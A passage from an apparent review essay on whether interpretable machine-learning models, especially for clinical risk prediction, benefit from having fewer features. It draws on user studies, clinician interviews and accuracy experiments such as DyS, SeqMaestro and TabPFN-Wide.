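People read the sparse linear model and the COGAM faster than the full GAM, and remembered them better. But they answered the what-if questions best with the full GAM and worst with the sparse linear model, with the COGAM again in the middle. With a curve they could read two heights off the graph and compare them. With a bar they had to multiply, and some got lost when the multiplier was negative. (On which explanation people found easiest to understand, the paper contradicts itself.)

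The model that was easiest to take in and remember was the least useful for working out how the risk would change if something else changed, which is the question a patient is most likely to ask. This suggests that "easy to explain" is more than one property. The experiment changed both the number of features and the way they were drawn, so it doesn't show which caused the difference, although the participants' comments were mostly about the bars.

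The people in both experiments were also unusually good at reading charts. Of the 1,858 who attempted the second experiment, only 398 passed a chart-reading test. Abdul and colleagues conclude that most lay users are not qualified enough to interpret explanations like these, and for those users, cutting the number of curves from twelve to five may not be enough.

### Kinks

Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence about wiggly curves in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*. They fitted three types of GAM to 20 real datasets, chose 144 of the resulting shape functions and removed all labels, leaving only the curves. Then 57 people who had passed a test on reading line graphs rated how much mental effort the curves demanded, from 1 to 9.

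The best predictor of a curve's average rating was its number of kinks, meaning its peaks and troughs. Kruschel and colleagues obtained the formula

$$\text{rated load} = 1.724 + 1.377\,\ln(1 + \text{kinks}),$$

which explained 86.4% of the variance in the average ratings. The logarithm means that the first kinks matter most. Going from none to one adds almost a full point, while going from 11 to 12 adds about a tenth of a point. A count of visual chunks did almost as well, at 85.7%, so the choice between the two measures is of little importance.

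Kruschel and colleagues trained three GAMs on the same data, and the curves for the same feature had 4, 6 and 50 kinks. The formula gives these curves loads of 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1. So the choice of fitting software can change the effort of reading one feature from fairly low to high, even when the model's features stay the same. This supports Koike's complaint that the curves of popular GAM methods are often too irregular to interpret.

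The 86.4% is for averages over at least 12 people per curve, and individuals agree less. When participants had to say which of two curves demanded more effort, the formula matched their choice 75.4% of the time, and even the group's average rating matched their choice only 80.3% of the time. More importantly for feature selection, Kruschel and colleagues say they did not measure the effort of reading several curves together, so nobody can use their formula to decide whether five jagged curves take more effort to read than ten smooth ones.

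### Readers in a hurry

The earlier experiments mostly let people take as long as they liked. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when time is limited. They first simulated the experiment, with small decision trees in place of human participants. Some trees could use all the weights in an explanation, and others only the two largest. When the task was to predict the model's output, the trees that could use all the weights did equally well with complete and sparse explanations, while those limited to two did better with sparse ones.

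The researchers then repeated the tasks with people, who had to diagnose aliens from traits such as how much they glowed. An on-screen countdown stood in for limited capacity. Under time pressure, people given sparse explanations did better than those given complete ones, but only among the better-performing half of participants. The difference across all participants was not significant. The 156 people who passed the comprehension checks were split into many groups, typically of only about ten, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. It is plausible that a short list helps most when time is short, but these results are only slight evidence for it.

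The result was clearer when people had to tell whether an imaginary doctor had used a forbidden trait in a diagnosis. Those given complete explanations did best, and those given sparse ones did significantly worse. The sparse explanations set some small but real weights to zero, which could include the weight of the forbidden trait.

Nofshin and colleagues shortened the explanations but not the model, so the model still used features that the explanations left out, as happens with a "top ten" chart. The harm they found is therefore a reason to prefer a model with few features over a large model with a short summary.

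### Which features, at the same length

None of these experiments held the number of features fixed and changed only how well people understood the features. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, October 2026) made this comparison with models that all had five features.

They measured understanding with the Feature Understandability Scale, a questionnaire that people fill in once for each feature. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) describe its two parts in *Improving Explanations*, an earlier trial of the method that did not include a test on readers. One part covers whether people know what the feature is and how it is measured, and the other covers how it relates to the outcome. The questionnaire has eight statements for a numerical feature and nine for a categorical one, each with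 five possible answers. A feature's score is the average over everyone who rated it.

In the October study, people rated the features of two public datasets. One contains 19 facts about customers of a telephone company, some of whom left for a competitor. The other has 24 body measurements, which a model uses to predict whether a person smokes. The researchers chose five features from each dataset in two ways. First they took the five most important for prediction, as is usual. Then they took the eight or nine most important and kept the five that people understood best.

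For the smoking data, the usual method chose the liver enzyme GTP, creatinine, height, gender and haemoglobin. The alternative kept height, gender and haemoglobin but replaced GTP and creatinine with age and weight. The researchers trained a random forest on each set, used SHAP to identify which features drove each prediction, and turned the result into a sentence or two of plain English.

Switching to better-understood features barely changed balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both classes. It went from 75.35% to 75.25% for the telephone customers and from 75.40% to 75.54% for the smokers. This is probably because the features just below the top five were nearly as informative as the ones they replaced.

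Sixty people then saw pairs of explanations for the same case and chose the one they understood better. They chose the one with the more understandable features an estimated 64.5% of the time for the telephone data and about 71.5% for the smoking data, both significantly more often than chance. Another 59 people rated the explanations separately, on a scale from 10 to 50. The ratings of the two kinds of explanation differed by 1.03 points for the telephone data and 0.08 for the smoking data, and neither difference was significant.

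The two results are compatible. A person who sees both versions side by side can notice a small advantage that disappears in separate ratings, because some people rate everything high and others rate everything low. But the separate ratings may be closer to real use, since a patient or doctor normally sees only one explanation. Rossberg and colleagues also note that they asked which explanation people felt they understood, and did not test whether they had understood it. The two can differ, as with Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' participants, who felt more confident in a model without using it any better.

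Even so, length alone can't easily explain the side-by-side result, because every model had five features. The result also shows why we should be careful about applying findings from laypeople to expert readers. The laypeople who rated the body measurements gave relatively low scores to creatinine and the liver enzyme, which most doctors know well. Rossberg and colleagues recommend giving the questionnaire to the people who will read the explanations. If doctors had filled it in, the selection might well have kept creatinine and the enzyme.

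## Interviews: what clinicians ask of a model's inputs

Doctors who have to type a patient's data into a risk calculator say they want few inputs. Doctors and nurses whose hospital software already holds the data are more likely to complain that the model leaves something out. Clinicians therefore seem to want few inputs mostly to avoid typing, and interviews are only weak evidence that experts find a model easier to understand when it has fewer features.

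### A result in under a minute

The VOCAL-Penn score is an online calculator that estimates the risk that surgery will kill a patient with cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) or make their liver disease much worse. More than 15,000 people use it each year, which is unusual for a medical prediction model. For *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools*, Khan, Bolas and Mahmud (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians to find out what makes them adopt such tools. Fifteen were liver specialists, most worked in academic hospitals, and nine used the score regularly.

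Each participant watched a demonstration of the calculator and then answered questions for about half an hour by video. Two researchers labelled the passages in the transcripts by topic and grouped the labels into five themes:

- efficiency: few inputs and a quick result
- accessibility: free to use, on a phone or inside the hospital's record system
- transparency: clearly defined inputs, and documentation of how the developers built and tested the model
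- accuracy: better predictions than existing scores, confirmed in other hospitals
- generalisability: development data from patients like the clinician's own.

Participants preferred tools with few variables that gave a result in under a minute. One participant liked VOCAL-Penn because there were "not a lot of numbers that you have to put into this model".

But VOCAL-Penn has nine inputs, more than any of the three older scores that Khan and colleagues compare it with. The Mayo risk score has six, Child–Pugh has five and MELD-Na has four. One participant trusted VOCAL-Penn because it was more accurate than the Mayo score. These clinicians seem to want a list that is short enough to fill in during a consultation, and within that limit they will accept extra inputs for better predictions. (The sample may be kinder to the score than most doctors would be. Eighteen of the 22 already knew it,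 and Mahmud helped to develop it.)

One of the nine inputs, the ASA class, is a rating of a patient's general fitness that anaesthetists use every day. A participant from another specialty had to look it up and then wondered whether the patient was "really a two or three". Removing that input might help such a doctor more than removing two routine blood tests. This fits the experiments with laypeople, in which a new concept slowed readers down far more than an extra line did.

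### Typing and understanding

A model with few inputs can save a clinician the work of finding and typing in values (the entry burden) and of understanding what the model does with them (the explanation burden). Only the explanation burden concerns interpretability, but nearly everything that Khan and colleagues' participants said about the number of inputs concerns the entry burden. Khan and colleagues recommend including only essential predictors and list this advice under interpretability, but they note that participants had "not directly discussed" it.

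Software can remove most of the work of entering a model's inputs. Several participants wanted the calculator to take laboratory values straight from the patient's record. Once it does, a model with 90 inputs takes no longer to fill in than one with nine. *Optimal intensive care outcome prediction over time using machine learning* similarly argues that electronic records make it less important for a model to be simple to implement.

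A doctor who wants to follow the prediction still has to understand nine effects in one model and 90 in the other, regardless of how those numbers came about. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* argues that some health professionals need a substantial amount of time to understand a model. Some participants in that study rushed through the questionnaire.

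*Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* (Barry, Purdue and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 nurses, doctors and other staff in an intensive care unit for heart and chest surgery. The two burdens also came up separately in these interviews, with complaints about clicking and record-keeping raised as workflow problems and transparency as a condition for trusting the system.

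### Eight inputs, and requests for more

Having few inputs is not enough to make a model easy to explain, as the unpopularity of Q-ADDS, a warning score used at two hospitals in Brisbane, suggests. Q-ADDS estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate from eight observations, such as heart rate, temperature and level of consciousness. Nurses record these anyway, and software calculates the score. For *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors who worked with the score's alerts.

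Nurses had received training in Q-ADDS but complained that nobody at the hospital seemed to understand how it produced its scores. Doctors wanted to see how strongly, and in which direction, each variable affected the score. The list of inputs was already short, but they could not see how the model used those inputs.

Participants also missed information that the Q-ADDS screen did not show, including the patient's illnesses, medication and earlier readings. Suppose two patients have an oxygen saturation of 90%. One has a chronic lung disease and is always at about 90%, while the other was at 98% this morning. A model that uses only the latest reading treats them alike, but a doctor would hurry to the second patient. One junior doctor described the opposite mistake, an unnecessary alert. Nurses had to report in the middle of the night that a patient's blood pressure had fallen to 89, just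 below the alert threshold of 90, although the patient was normally at 95 and felt fine.

A registrar called the trend "the biggest thing" in the data. A trend takes at least two numbers, so including it requires more features even if the hospital takes no more measurements. A selection algorithm may keep the latest value of a blood test but drop its mean because the mean adds little accuracy. A clinician then can't see whether a high value is new or normal for that patient.

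Clinicians also valued models that picked up several small changes at once. A slight fever and a slightly fast heartbeat are not alarming separately, but together they can be an early sign of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A junior doctor said a tool that pointed this out could settle the decision to order blood cultures. According to Blythe and colleagues, *Tell me something interesting* (Eini-Porat, Amir and colleagues, 2022) found that intensive care clinicians also valued trends and small changes across several vital signs. A model cut down to its one or two strongest predictors would miss such patterns.

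The model itself can still be small. Blythe and colleagues recommend an interface that shows which predictors the model includes and how much each contributes, and that gives easy access to relevant data the model does not use. An interface for a model with eight features could do this by showing the patient's medication and yesterday's readings on the same screen as the features and their contributions.

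### When the list omits something the expert would check

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, asked ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto to imagine a model that disagreed with their own impression of a patient. For the six who worked in intensive care, it was an alarm that warned of a cardiac arrest they had not expected. For the four in the emergency department, it was a score that put a patient who seemed generally well in a high-risk category. The clinicians wanted to know which variables had driven the prediction, so that they could compare it with their own judgement. They also wanted to know what the model lacked, such as part of the patient's history. They would accept a less accurate model if it was clear why it fell short. (Most of the ten already knew something about machine learning, so other doctors may ask for less.)

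A doctor who disagrees with a prediction has to work out whether the model has picked up something the doctor missed, or the other way round. Say that the doctor would normally check kidney function. If it is in the model, the doctor can see how much it counted. If it isn't, there are at least three possible reasons:

1. Kidney function has no bearing on the outcome.
2. It does, but another feature in the model carries nearly the same information.
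3. The dataset never contained it.

The doctor can trust the prediction in the first case and should adjust it in the third, but a list of the selected features looks the same in all three.

The second case is harder because feature selection has worked as intended. The dropped test agrees with the one in the model for most patients, so dropping it barely reduces average accuracy. But the two tests may disagree for the patient being treated. The doctor would then want to see both results, and it is reasonable to distrust a model that uses only one. A modeller could help by stating why each familiar feature is missing.

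Clinicians judge models by the features they contain. One of Khan and colleagues' participants had confidence in VOCAL-Penn because it included the variables that seemed relevant. Nurses in *Perception of AI Symptom Models in Oncology Nursing* named temperature and respiration as factors a model needed, and one also wanted to see the patient's earlier trend. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) mentions earlier studies in which experts preferred longer rules to shorter ones.

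A short list of inputs makes gaps easier to notice, if the clinician can see it. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* describes a small linear model that showed clinicians the factors behind each prediction. Some patients were on BIPAP, a machine that pushes air into the lungs through a mask. The model could not distinguish patients who needed it for long-standing sleep apnoea from those whose breathing was failing. Its developers argue that a clinician would know the reason and could interpret the score accordingly. This is plausible, but laypeople shown a model's coefficients were sometimes worse at catching its bad predictions, so someone would need to test whether clinicians actually make this correction.

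### Short displays of larger models

When clinicians ask for something short, they may mean the explanation and not the model. Tonekaboni and colleagues conclude that explanations should be "parsimonious" and should suggest actions that a clinician can take. They point out that highlighting a patient's age, even if it is an important feature, doesn't help when the next steps are the same at every age. Dropping age from the model for that reason might make the predictions worse. Leaving it out of the displayed explanation wouldn't change the predictions, although the explanation would then be incomplete.

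In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (2026), Jung, Zerlik and colleagues showed designs for explanation displays to four doctors and four nurses in intensive care at a German university hospital. The planned system would recommend ventilator settings. One display showed feature importance, which is how much each measurement influenced the recommendation. Participants could choose a bar chart of the top seven features, a bar chart of all of them, or a table of how the importances had changed over time. Both groups chose the top seven.

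The nurses read the chart correctly and mostly agreed that it was easy to understand, but they doubted that nursing staff would use it in daily work. The doctors rated it well, though one asked what consequences they were supposed to draw from it. So even a short, clear explanation can be of no use to experts if it does not help with their task.

Despite the preference for a short chart, the doctors chose the most detailed version of a separate display for the model's inputs, with every value and when it was measured. The nurses chose the most concise version, which listed only whether each value was available. Domain experts in the same unit can evidently want quite different amounts of detail.

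The doctors also rejected a third display, which approximated the system with a few simple if-then rules. Three of the four found the rules easy to understand, but all four thought them unsuitable for clinical work, and two wrote that they could give "false security". They objected partly because the rules made the system look simpler than it was, which would not apply to a small glass-box model, since its rules or curves are the whole model. They also feared that inexperienced colleagues might learn medically unproven rules from the display, a concern that would apply to a glass-box model too.

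Eight people reacted to mock-ups that used no real patients or predictions. The doctors, unlike the nurses, had worked on the project before, which may explain some of the difference between the two groups.

### How often simplicity comes up

Baldwin, Loebel-Davidsohn and colleagues (2022), in *Real-World Implementation of Precision Psychiatry*, reviewed research on what helps or hinders the use of tests and prediction models that tailor psychiatric care to the patient. They screened 93,886 records and found 28 relevant studies, only two of which mentioned the value of a model that is simple and quick to use.

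| Issue | Studies, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Possible psychological harm to patients | 11 |
| Cost and time | 9 |
| Poor accuracy or usefulness | 8 |
| Complexity or poor transparency | 5 |
| Simplicity and speed wanted | 2 |
| Routinely collected predictors wanted | 1 |
| Several kinds of data wanted, for accuracy | 1 |

The review shows that simplicity competes with many other concerns. A model with five features still has to be accurate, and someone still has to tell a patient about a high risk. But the review doesn't show that psychiatrists don't care about simplicity. Twelve of the studies were about genetic testing, where nobody types in the features one by one, and only six were about prediction models or risk calculators. Some complaints were that tools took too long for a short consultation, which is close to a wish for fewer inputs.

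### From stated needs to better decisions

Interviews are a good way to learn why experts reject a model. An accuracy score would not have shown that a doctor from another specialty struggles with the ASA class, or that nurses understand a chart but see no use for it. But interviews are a poor way to rank such reasons. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of their five themes matters most, because they drew the themes from the conversations and did not ask participants to set priorities.

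Interviews also can't show whether experts make better decisions with fewer features. That would take an experiment in which doctors use models of different lengths on the same cases, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' participants did with apartments. A short search of PubMed and arXiv turns up no such experiment. Researchers have varied other things:

- *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) varied how detailed the explanations were in breast cancer care.
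- *EXMOS* (2024) compared three explanation dashboards with 70 healthcare experts.
- *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) compared ways of presenting treatment recommendations to intensive care clinicians.

An older experiment did vary the number of features that experts saw, but without a model. Collins's *Additional information* describes a 1973 report by the psychologist Paul Slovic on people who predict horse races. They picked the 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables they most wanted from 88 about the horses and their past races, then made predictions with each set. According to an account on the website Daily Speculations, eight expert handicappers were on average as accurate with five variables as with 40, though three got worse with more information and two got better. All eight became more confident.

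Eight handicappers are too few to support a firm conclusion, and they combined the variables in their heads, which a model would do for them. But the result is a reason for caution about the requests in Brisbane, because clinicians who see more of a patient's data may feel surer of their decisions without making better ones. A shorter model may not help them either, since the handicappers did no better on average with five variables than with 40.

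## Computer experiments: what accuracy is lost when features are cut

About fifty of the 2,410 features in Van Ness and Udell's data predict heart failure almost as well as all of them, but ten predict it noticeably worse. Experiments on DNA sequences suggest that the loss of accuracy depends at least as much on what each feature measures as on how many remain. When features far outnumber samples, the evidence that a readable model needs selection is weaker than it first appears, partly because the models that did well without a separate selection step were selecting features as they trained.

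### How DyS closes its gates

In DyS, the gate that multiplies each feature's curve depends on a number $m$ that training adjusts. The function that turns $m$ into a gate is the smooth step. If its width is 1, it equals 0 when $m$ is below −0.5, 1 when $m$ is above 0.5, and

$$s(m) = -2m^3 + \tfrac{3}{2}m + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

in between. At $m = 0$ the gate is half open, at −0.25 it is 0.16, and at −0.5 it is exactly 0. The sigmoid, a more common function with a similar shape, gets close to 0 but never reaches it, so with sigmoid gates every feature would keep some effect on the prediction.

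Training changes $m$ by following the slope of the function it minimises. The smooth step is flat below −0.5, so there is no slope to follow and a closed gate normally stays closed. A feature that looks useless early in training therefore can't easily return, even if it would have become useful after others dropped out.

Van Ness and Udell add two penalties to the prediction error. Ignoring pairs of features, they are

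$$\lambda \sum_j s_j \;-\; \tau \sum_j \big[\, s_j \log s_j + (1-s_j)\log(1-s_j) \,\big],$$

where $s_j$ is the gate for feature $j$. When every gate is 0 or 1, the first sum simply counts the open ones. On its own, though, this penalty would be easy to evade. The model could shrink a gate from 1 to 0.1 and make the curve ten times taller, which would leave the predictions unchanged and cut the penalty by 90%. The second penalty makes such half-measures costly, because it is zero for a gate at 0 or 1 and largest for a gate at 0.5.

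The modeller can set $\lambda$ but not the number of features, so getting exactly ten takes some searching. Van Ness and Udell use bisection. If $\lambda = 1$ leaves 60 features, for example, the procedure doubles $\lambda$ to 2, which might leave 25, and then to 4, which might leave six. Since six is too few, it tries the midpoint, 3, and keeps halving the interval until a model has ten features. Each attempt requires training all the single-feature curves again. The search could also run forever, because the count might jump from eleven to nine, with no value of $\lambda$ giving exactly ten.

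### Fifty features, then ten

The heart-failure data cover 672,296 adults, about 2.5% of whom had a recorded diagnosis of heart failure during follow-up. Most of the 2,410 features are measurements (1,464), drugs (614) or existing conditions (314). Van Ness and Udell compared DyS with four neural networks that are not directly interpretable and with the Cox model, the standard linear model for survival data. They ran every test ten times with different random seeds and averaged the AUC over the follow-up period.

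In the test with ten features, DyS selected its own features, while the other models all used ten selected by a Cox model with a lasso penalty.

| Model | AUC, all 2,410 features | AUC, ten features |
|---|---|---|
| DeepHit | 0.829 | 0.788 |
| SA Transformer | 0.812 | 0.798 |
| DRSA | 0.779 | 0.762 |
| DeepSurv | 0.536 | 0.784 |
| Cox | did not finish in 10 hours | 0.769 |
| DyS | 0.826 (with 45 to 65 features) | 0.799 |

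With about fifty features, DyS scored within 0.003 of the best network, a gap smaller than the variation between DyS's own runs. Going down to ten features lowered its score by another 0.027, which means about 27 more wrongly ranked pairs of patients in every 1,000. Whether having forty fewer features justifies that loss depends on what the hospital does with the predictions.

DeepSurv is the only model in the table that improved when features were cut. With all 2,410 features, it was barely better than guessing, and its results varied widely between runs. DeepHit performed well on the same data, so the problem was probably in how DeepSurv was trained, and better settings might have helped as much as cutting features did.

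The table doesn't support Van Ness and Udell's claim that DyS is "clearly the superior model" at ten features, which they credit to its ability to select features and predict at the same time. The transformer scored 0.798 with features picked by a linear model, and its gap of 0.001 from DyS is well within the noise. DyS does beat DeepHit by 0.011, but the two used different features, so the advantage could come from better features or a better model. Testing DeepHit and the transformer on DyS's ten features would have separated the two explanations.

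Van Ness and Udell also did not train DyS with all its gates open, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy DyS lost by going from 2,410 features to fifty. They left out gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and are often hard to beat on tabular data. The test patients came from the same hospital network as the training patients, and no doctor tried to use the model, so the experiment measures only accuracy for similar patients.

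A fifty-feature model is also more work to read than its feature count suggests, because DyS draws a separate version of each curve for each of the 100 points in time at which it predicts. Even the ten-feature model has 1,000 single-feature curves. The differences between versions can matter. For example, a higher body temperature raised the predicted chance of heart failure at one year but lowered it at three. In a later paper on a successor called DNAMite, Van Ness and Udell concede that DyS's curves are harder to interpret than they need to be, because the curves describe the chance that the event happens *at* a given time. Doctors usually want the chance that it happens *by* then, and one set of curves can't be converted into the other.

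### Ten features from a DNA sequence

DyS was tested at two sizes. Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026), in *SeqMaestro*, recorded the accuracy at every step on the way down. Their system takes DNA or RNA sequences that belong to one of two classes and fits several kinds of readable model to them: sparse linear models, GAMs and decision trees. It then cuts each model to ten features:

1. Rank the features by how much the fitted model relies on them.
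2. If the model ignores some of them completely, drop all of those.
3. Otherwise drop the weakest quarter, or only the weakest one if 30 or fewer remain.
4. Refit the model and repeat until ten are left.

The table gives the AUC on held-out sequences for six tasks. For each task, it lists the best of nine readable models before features were cut, the best of nine afterwards, and the best set of boosted trees as a black-box comparison.

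| What the model predicts | Held-out sequences | All features | Ten features | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How soon a gene-silencing mark returns after DNA is copied | 1,158 | 0.869 | 0.867 | 0.858 |
| Where the enzyme that reads genes pauses | 99,935 | 0.978 | 0.960 | 0.981 |
| Dependence on the protein eIF4E, from the letters before the coding region | 427 | 0.671 | 0.688 | 0.640 |
| The same, from the start of the coding region | 476 | 0.877 | 0.872 | 0.868 |
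| The same, from the end of the molecule | 452 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.726 |
| How the protein PTBP1 affects splicing | 178 | 0.864 | 0.875 | 0.857 |

Only the second and third eIF4E tasks compare a model with its own reduced version, and the losses there are 0.005 and zero. Ten features appear to be enough in nearly every task, but in the other four the two scores come from different models, so their difference doesn't measure the loss from cutting features from either one. The apparent gain for PTBP1 rests on 178 sequences and is probably noise.

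The clearest loss is for pausing, where the test set is large enough to make a drop of 0.018 meaningful. The best ten-feature model puts 4.0% of pairs in the wrong order, almost twice the 2.2% for the best full model. The drop looks small because both scores are high.

The kind of feature matters more than the number. Some of the models could use only single positions, such as whether the 25th letter is a G. Others could use features that a language model had written as short programs, such as the number of times C is followed by G anywhere in the sequence. In the first task, cutting the models to ten features lowered accuracy from about 0.81 to about 0.64 for those limited to single positions, while those with programmed features kept their accuracy. A model using only the density of CG pairs scored 0.84. This one feature was much more useful than ten single positions because the signal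 is spread over the whole 200-letter sequence.

In the pausing task, by contrast, the relevant letters sit close to the pause. The ten features selected for a GAM from 404 single-position features all lay within about a dozen letters of each other. After the cut, every readable model scored between 0.92 and 0.96 on this task, whichever kind of feature it used.

A count of CG pairs is a new feature computed from all 200 letters, so much of SeqMaestro's success comes from feature extraction rather than selection. This matters little for DNA, where a machine reads the whole sequence anyway and a biologist can easily understand the count. It would matter for a hospital that hoped to save money by running fewer blood tests, since an extracted feature could still require all of them. The tasks may also be unusually easy to summarise. In the first one, a plain logistic regression on the frequencies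 of the 16 two-letter combinations scored 0.867, the same as the best ten-feature model.

### 57 tumours and 54,675 features

Neither experiment tests the claim that selection may be necessary in genomics, because the heart-failure data have far more patients than features and SeqMaestro's features were partly custom-made. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, where they use gene activity in 57 breast tumours, with 54,675 features for each, to predict whether a tumour is HER2-positive, meaning that it makes too much of a growth-promoting protein.

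The Bayesian-TPNN model is a sum of components, like a GAM, but each component can combine any number of features. The possible components are too numerous to list in advance, because 54,675 features form 1.5 billion pairs and 27 trillion triples, so the model searches for components as it trains. At each step it proposes a small change, such as adding a component, removing one or swapping a feature. It accepts the change at random, with a higher probability if the change improves the fit or keeps the model simple. One kind of proposal copies an existing component and adds a feature to the copy, so the search can build up to combinations of three or four features without giving up the smaller components it started from.

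Bayesian-TPNN reached an AUC of 0.949, compared with 0.953 for XGBoost, a popular black-box version of boosted trees. A linear model reached only 0.545. Park and colleagues could not train neural additive models because there were too many features for their computers.

Bayesian-TPNN and XGBoost, the two methods that did well, had no separate selection step beforehand, but both selected features during training. Bayesian-TPNN's result therefore doesn't show that a readable model can handle gene data without selection. The settings that Park and colleagues tried allow at most 300 components, and the model's prior gives about three quarters of components a single feature, so at any one moment the model uses a few hundred features at most and ignores the other 54,000. Its predictions average over many such moments, which makes the total somewhat higher. XGBoost ignores any feature that none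 of its trees uses.

The accuracy of Bayesian-TPNN, a readable model, can depend partly on a black-box model. Bayesian-TPNN proposes some features more often than others, and in their experiments Park and colleagues set these odds with importance scores from a black-box model they had trained first. On Madelon, an artificial dataset with 500 mostly useless features, the scores raised the AUC from 0.739 to 0.854.

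The failure of the neural additive models is weak evidence about whether selection is necessary. With the network sizes that Park and colleagues used, one curve per feature takes about 350 million parameters, or 1.4 gigabytes. Training needs perhaps four times as much memory to hold intermediate values, and their graphics card had 24 gigabytes. More efficient software could probably have trained the version without feature pairs. It might have overfitted badly with so few tumours, but nobody has shown that it would.

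There is also reason to doubt the linear model's result. Park and colleagues blame its lack of interactions between genes, but eight of the ten most important components in their own model are single genes. HER2 status depends on one overactive gene, which a linear model should be able to detect. They tuned the settings of Bayesian-TPNN and XGBoost for this dataset but do not mention doing so for the linear model. A fair test of necessity would have included a carefully tuned ridge regression. If they held out a fifth of the tumours, as in their other experiments, each test set had only about 11.

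Like the chessboard example, Madelon shows the weakness of selecting features one at a time. Neural additive models scored 0.644 on it, and the component that Bayesian-TPNN ranked highest combined four features, so DyS would probably discard much of what matters in such data. An effect of one feature can be plotted as a curve and an effect of two as a surface, but an effect that depends on four features at once can't be drawn, so it is readable only in a formal sense.

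*SCAN* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a successor that avoids the slow random search. Each component starts with a weight for every feature, and the weights always add up to 1. A setting called the temperature controls how evenly they are spread. Three features with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1, but 0.993, 0.007 and almost nothing at a temperature of 0.2. Training gradually lowers the temperature. Unlike the gates in DyS, these weights never reach exactly zero, so SCAN removes the smallest ones afterwards. A second set of scores, shared by all components, helps remove useless features from the whole model. The paper applies SCAN to 12,502 gene-activity features to predict how breast cancers respond to treatment. This too is selection during training, so the newest readable models for gene data still select features, but no longer as a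 separate step.

### Black boxes that take every gene

Tabular foundation models more seriously challenge the idea that wide data require feature selection. The best known is TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. Its developers trained this transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on millions of artificial tables. A user gives it a whole training set together with the new cases, and it returns predictions in seconds without further training.

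The early 2025 version of TabPFN was meant for tables with up to 500 features, so anyone with gene data had to select features first. TabPFN-2.5, released that November, raised the limit to 2,000. In *TabPFN-Wide*, Kolberg, Eggensperger and Pfeifer (2025) continued the training on artificial tables with very many features and few samples. They report that the resulting model handles more than 50,000 features, predicts at least as well as the original, and copes better with irrelevant features.

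A model can now take in an entire gene dataset and predict well without anyone choosing genes for it, but it is hard to interpret. TabPFN has no curve for each gene and no list of weights, and its prediction for one patient depends on every patient in the training table. Kolberg and colleagues look at the model's attention scores, which measure how strongly it draws on each feature, and find that many of the top genes are already known to play a part in the disease. These scores can give biologists leads, but like any chart of top features, they cover only part of the model, and they don't show whether more activity of a gene raises or lowers the risk.

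TabPFN-Wide undermines the broad belief that any model will fail on such data unless someone cuts the features first. If accuracy is all that matters, the case for selection in genomics is therefore weaker than it was a few years ago. TabPFN-Wide does not contradict Van Ness and Udell's narrower remark that selection may be necessary for an *interpretable* model to perform well.

### Which selection method to use

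Modellers can choose from dozens of feature selection methods, and the elaborate ones are not reliably better. Bommert, Welchowski and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmark of filter methods for feature selection in high-dimensional gene expression survival data*, compared 14 filters on 11 datasets. The simplest filter, which keeps the genes whose activity varies most between patients, performed best. One plausible reason is that it does not use survival outcomes, so it cannot overfit to them, and with few patients the apparent link between a gene and survival is mostly noise.

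Neural networks may need different feature selection methods. In *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023) added useless features to real datasets. Some were pure noise, some were corrupted copies of real features, and some were combinations of real features. They judged each method by how well a network predicted with the selected features. On the harder versions, with corrupted copies or combinations, the classical methods did worse than a relative of the lasso that penalises a network's sensitivity to each feature.

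These benchmarks rank methods by the accuracy of the final model, so they are of little help to a biologist who wants to know which method finds the right genes.

### Patients whom the average hides

A model that loses little accuracy on average can still become much less accurate for a few people. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) compared many ways of fitting GAMs and found that GAMs that use very few features can miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups unfairly. They preferred GAMs built from decision trees, which tend to base their predictions on more features.

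In an invented example, one patient in 1,000 has a condition that raises the risk of a complication from 10% to 50%. Predicting the complication from this condition alone gives an AUC of 0.502, barely above guessing, because it helps to rank so few pairs of patients. A penalty on the number of features counts this feature the same as age, so training will almost certainly drop it. Average accuracy hardly changes, but the model now predicts a risk of about 10% for everyone with the condition, when their true risk is 50%. In a dataset the size of Van Ness and Udell's, about 670 people would have the condition.

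The data contain hundreds of features for conditions and drugs, many of which probably apply to few patients. The AUC of 0.826 is for the whole test set, so the fifty-feature model could still fail some groups badly. A modeller could easily check this by comparing the predicted and actual risk among patients who have each of the dropped conditions. The features whose absence does the most harm could then be put back, which would make the list slightly longer.

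Dropping features does not always hurt minorities. Estimates for rare groups rest on few patients, so a model that keeps every rare condition will err in the opposite direction for some of them. The effect in the example is easy to estimate from 670 patients, but it would be hard to estimate from seven, and leaving the feature out might then do less harm.

### Short reasons from a long model

Another objection is that the number of features in a model is the wrong thing to count. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) argue in *Improving Decision Sparsity* that people affected by a decision don't care about variables that played no part in it. Someone who is refused a loan wants to know the reason for that refusal, which may involve only a few features even if the model uses many.

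The Sparse Explanation Value, or SEV, is the smallest number of a person's features that must change to reference values before the model's decision changes. The reference could be a typical applicant whom the model approves.

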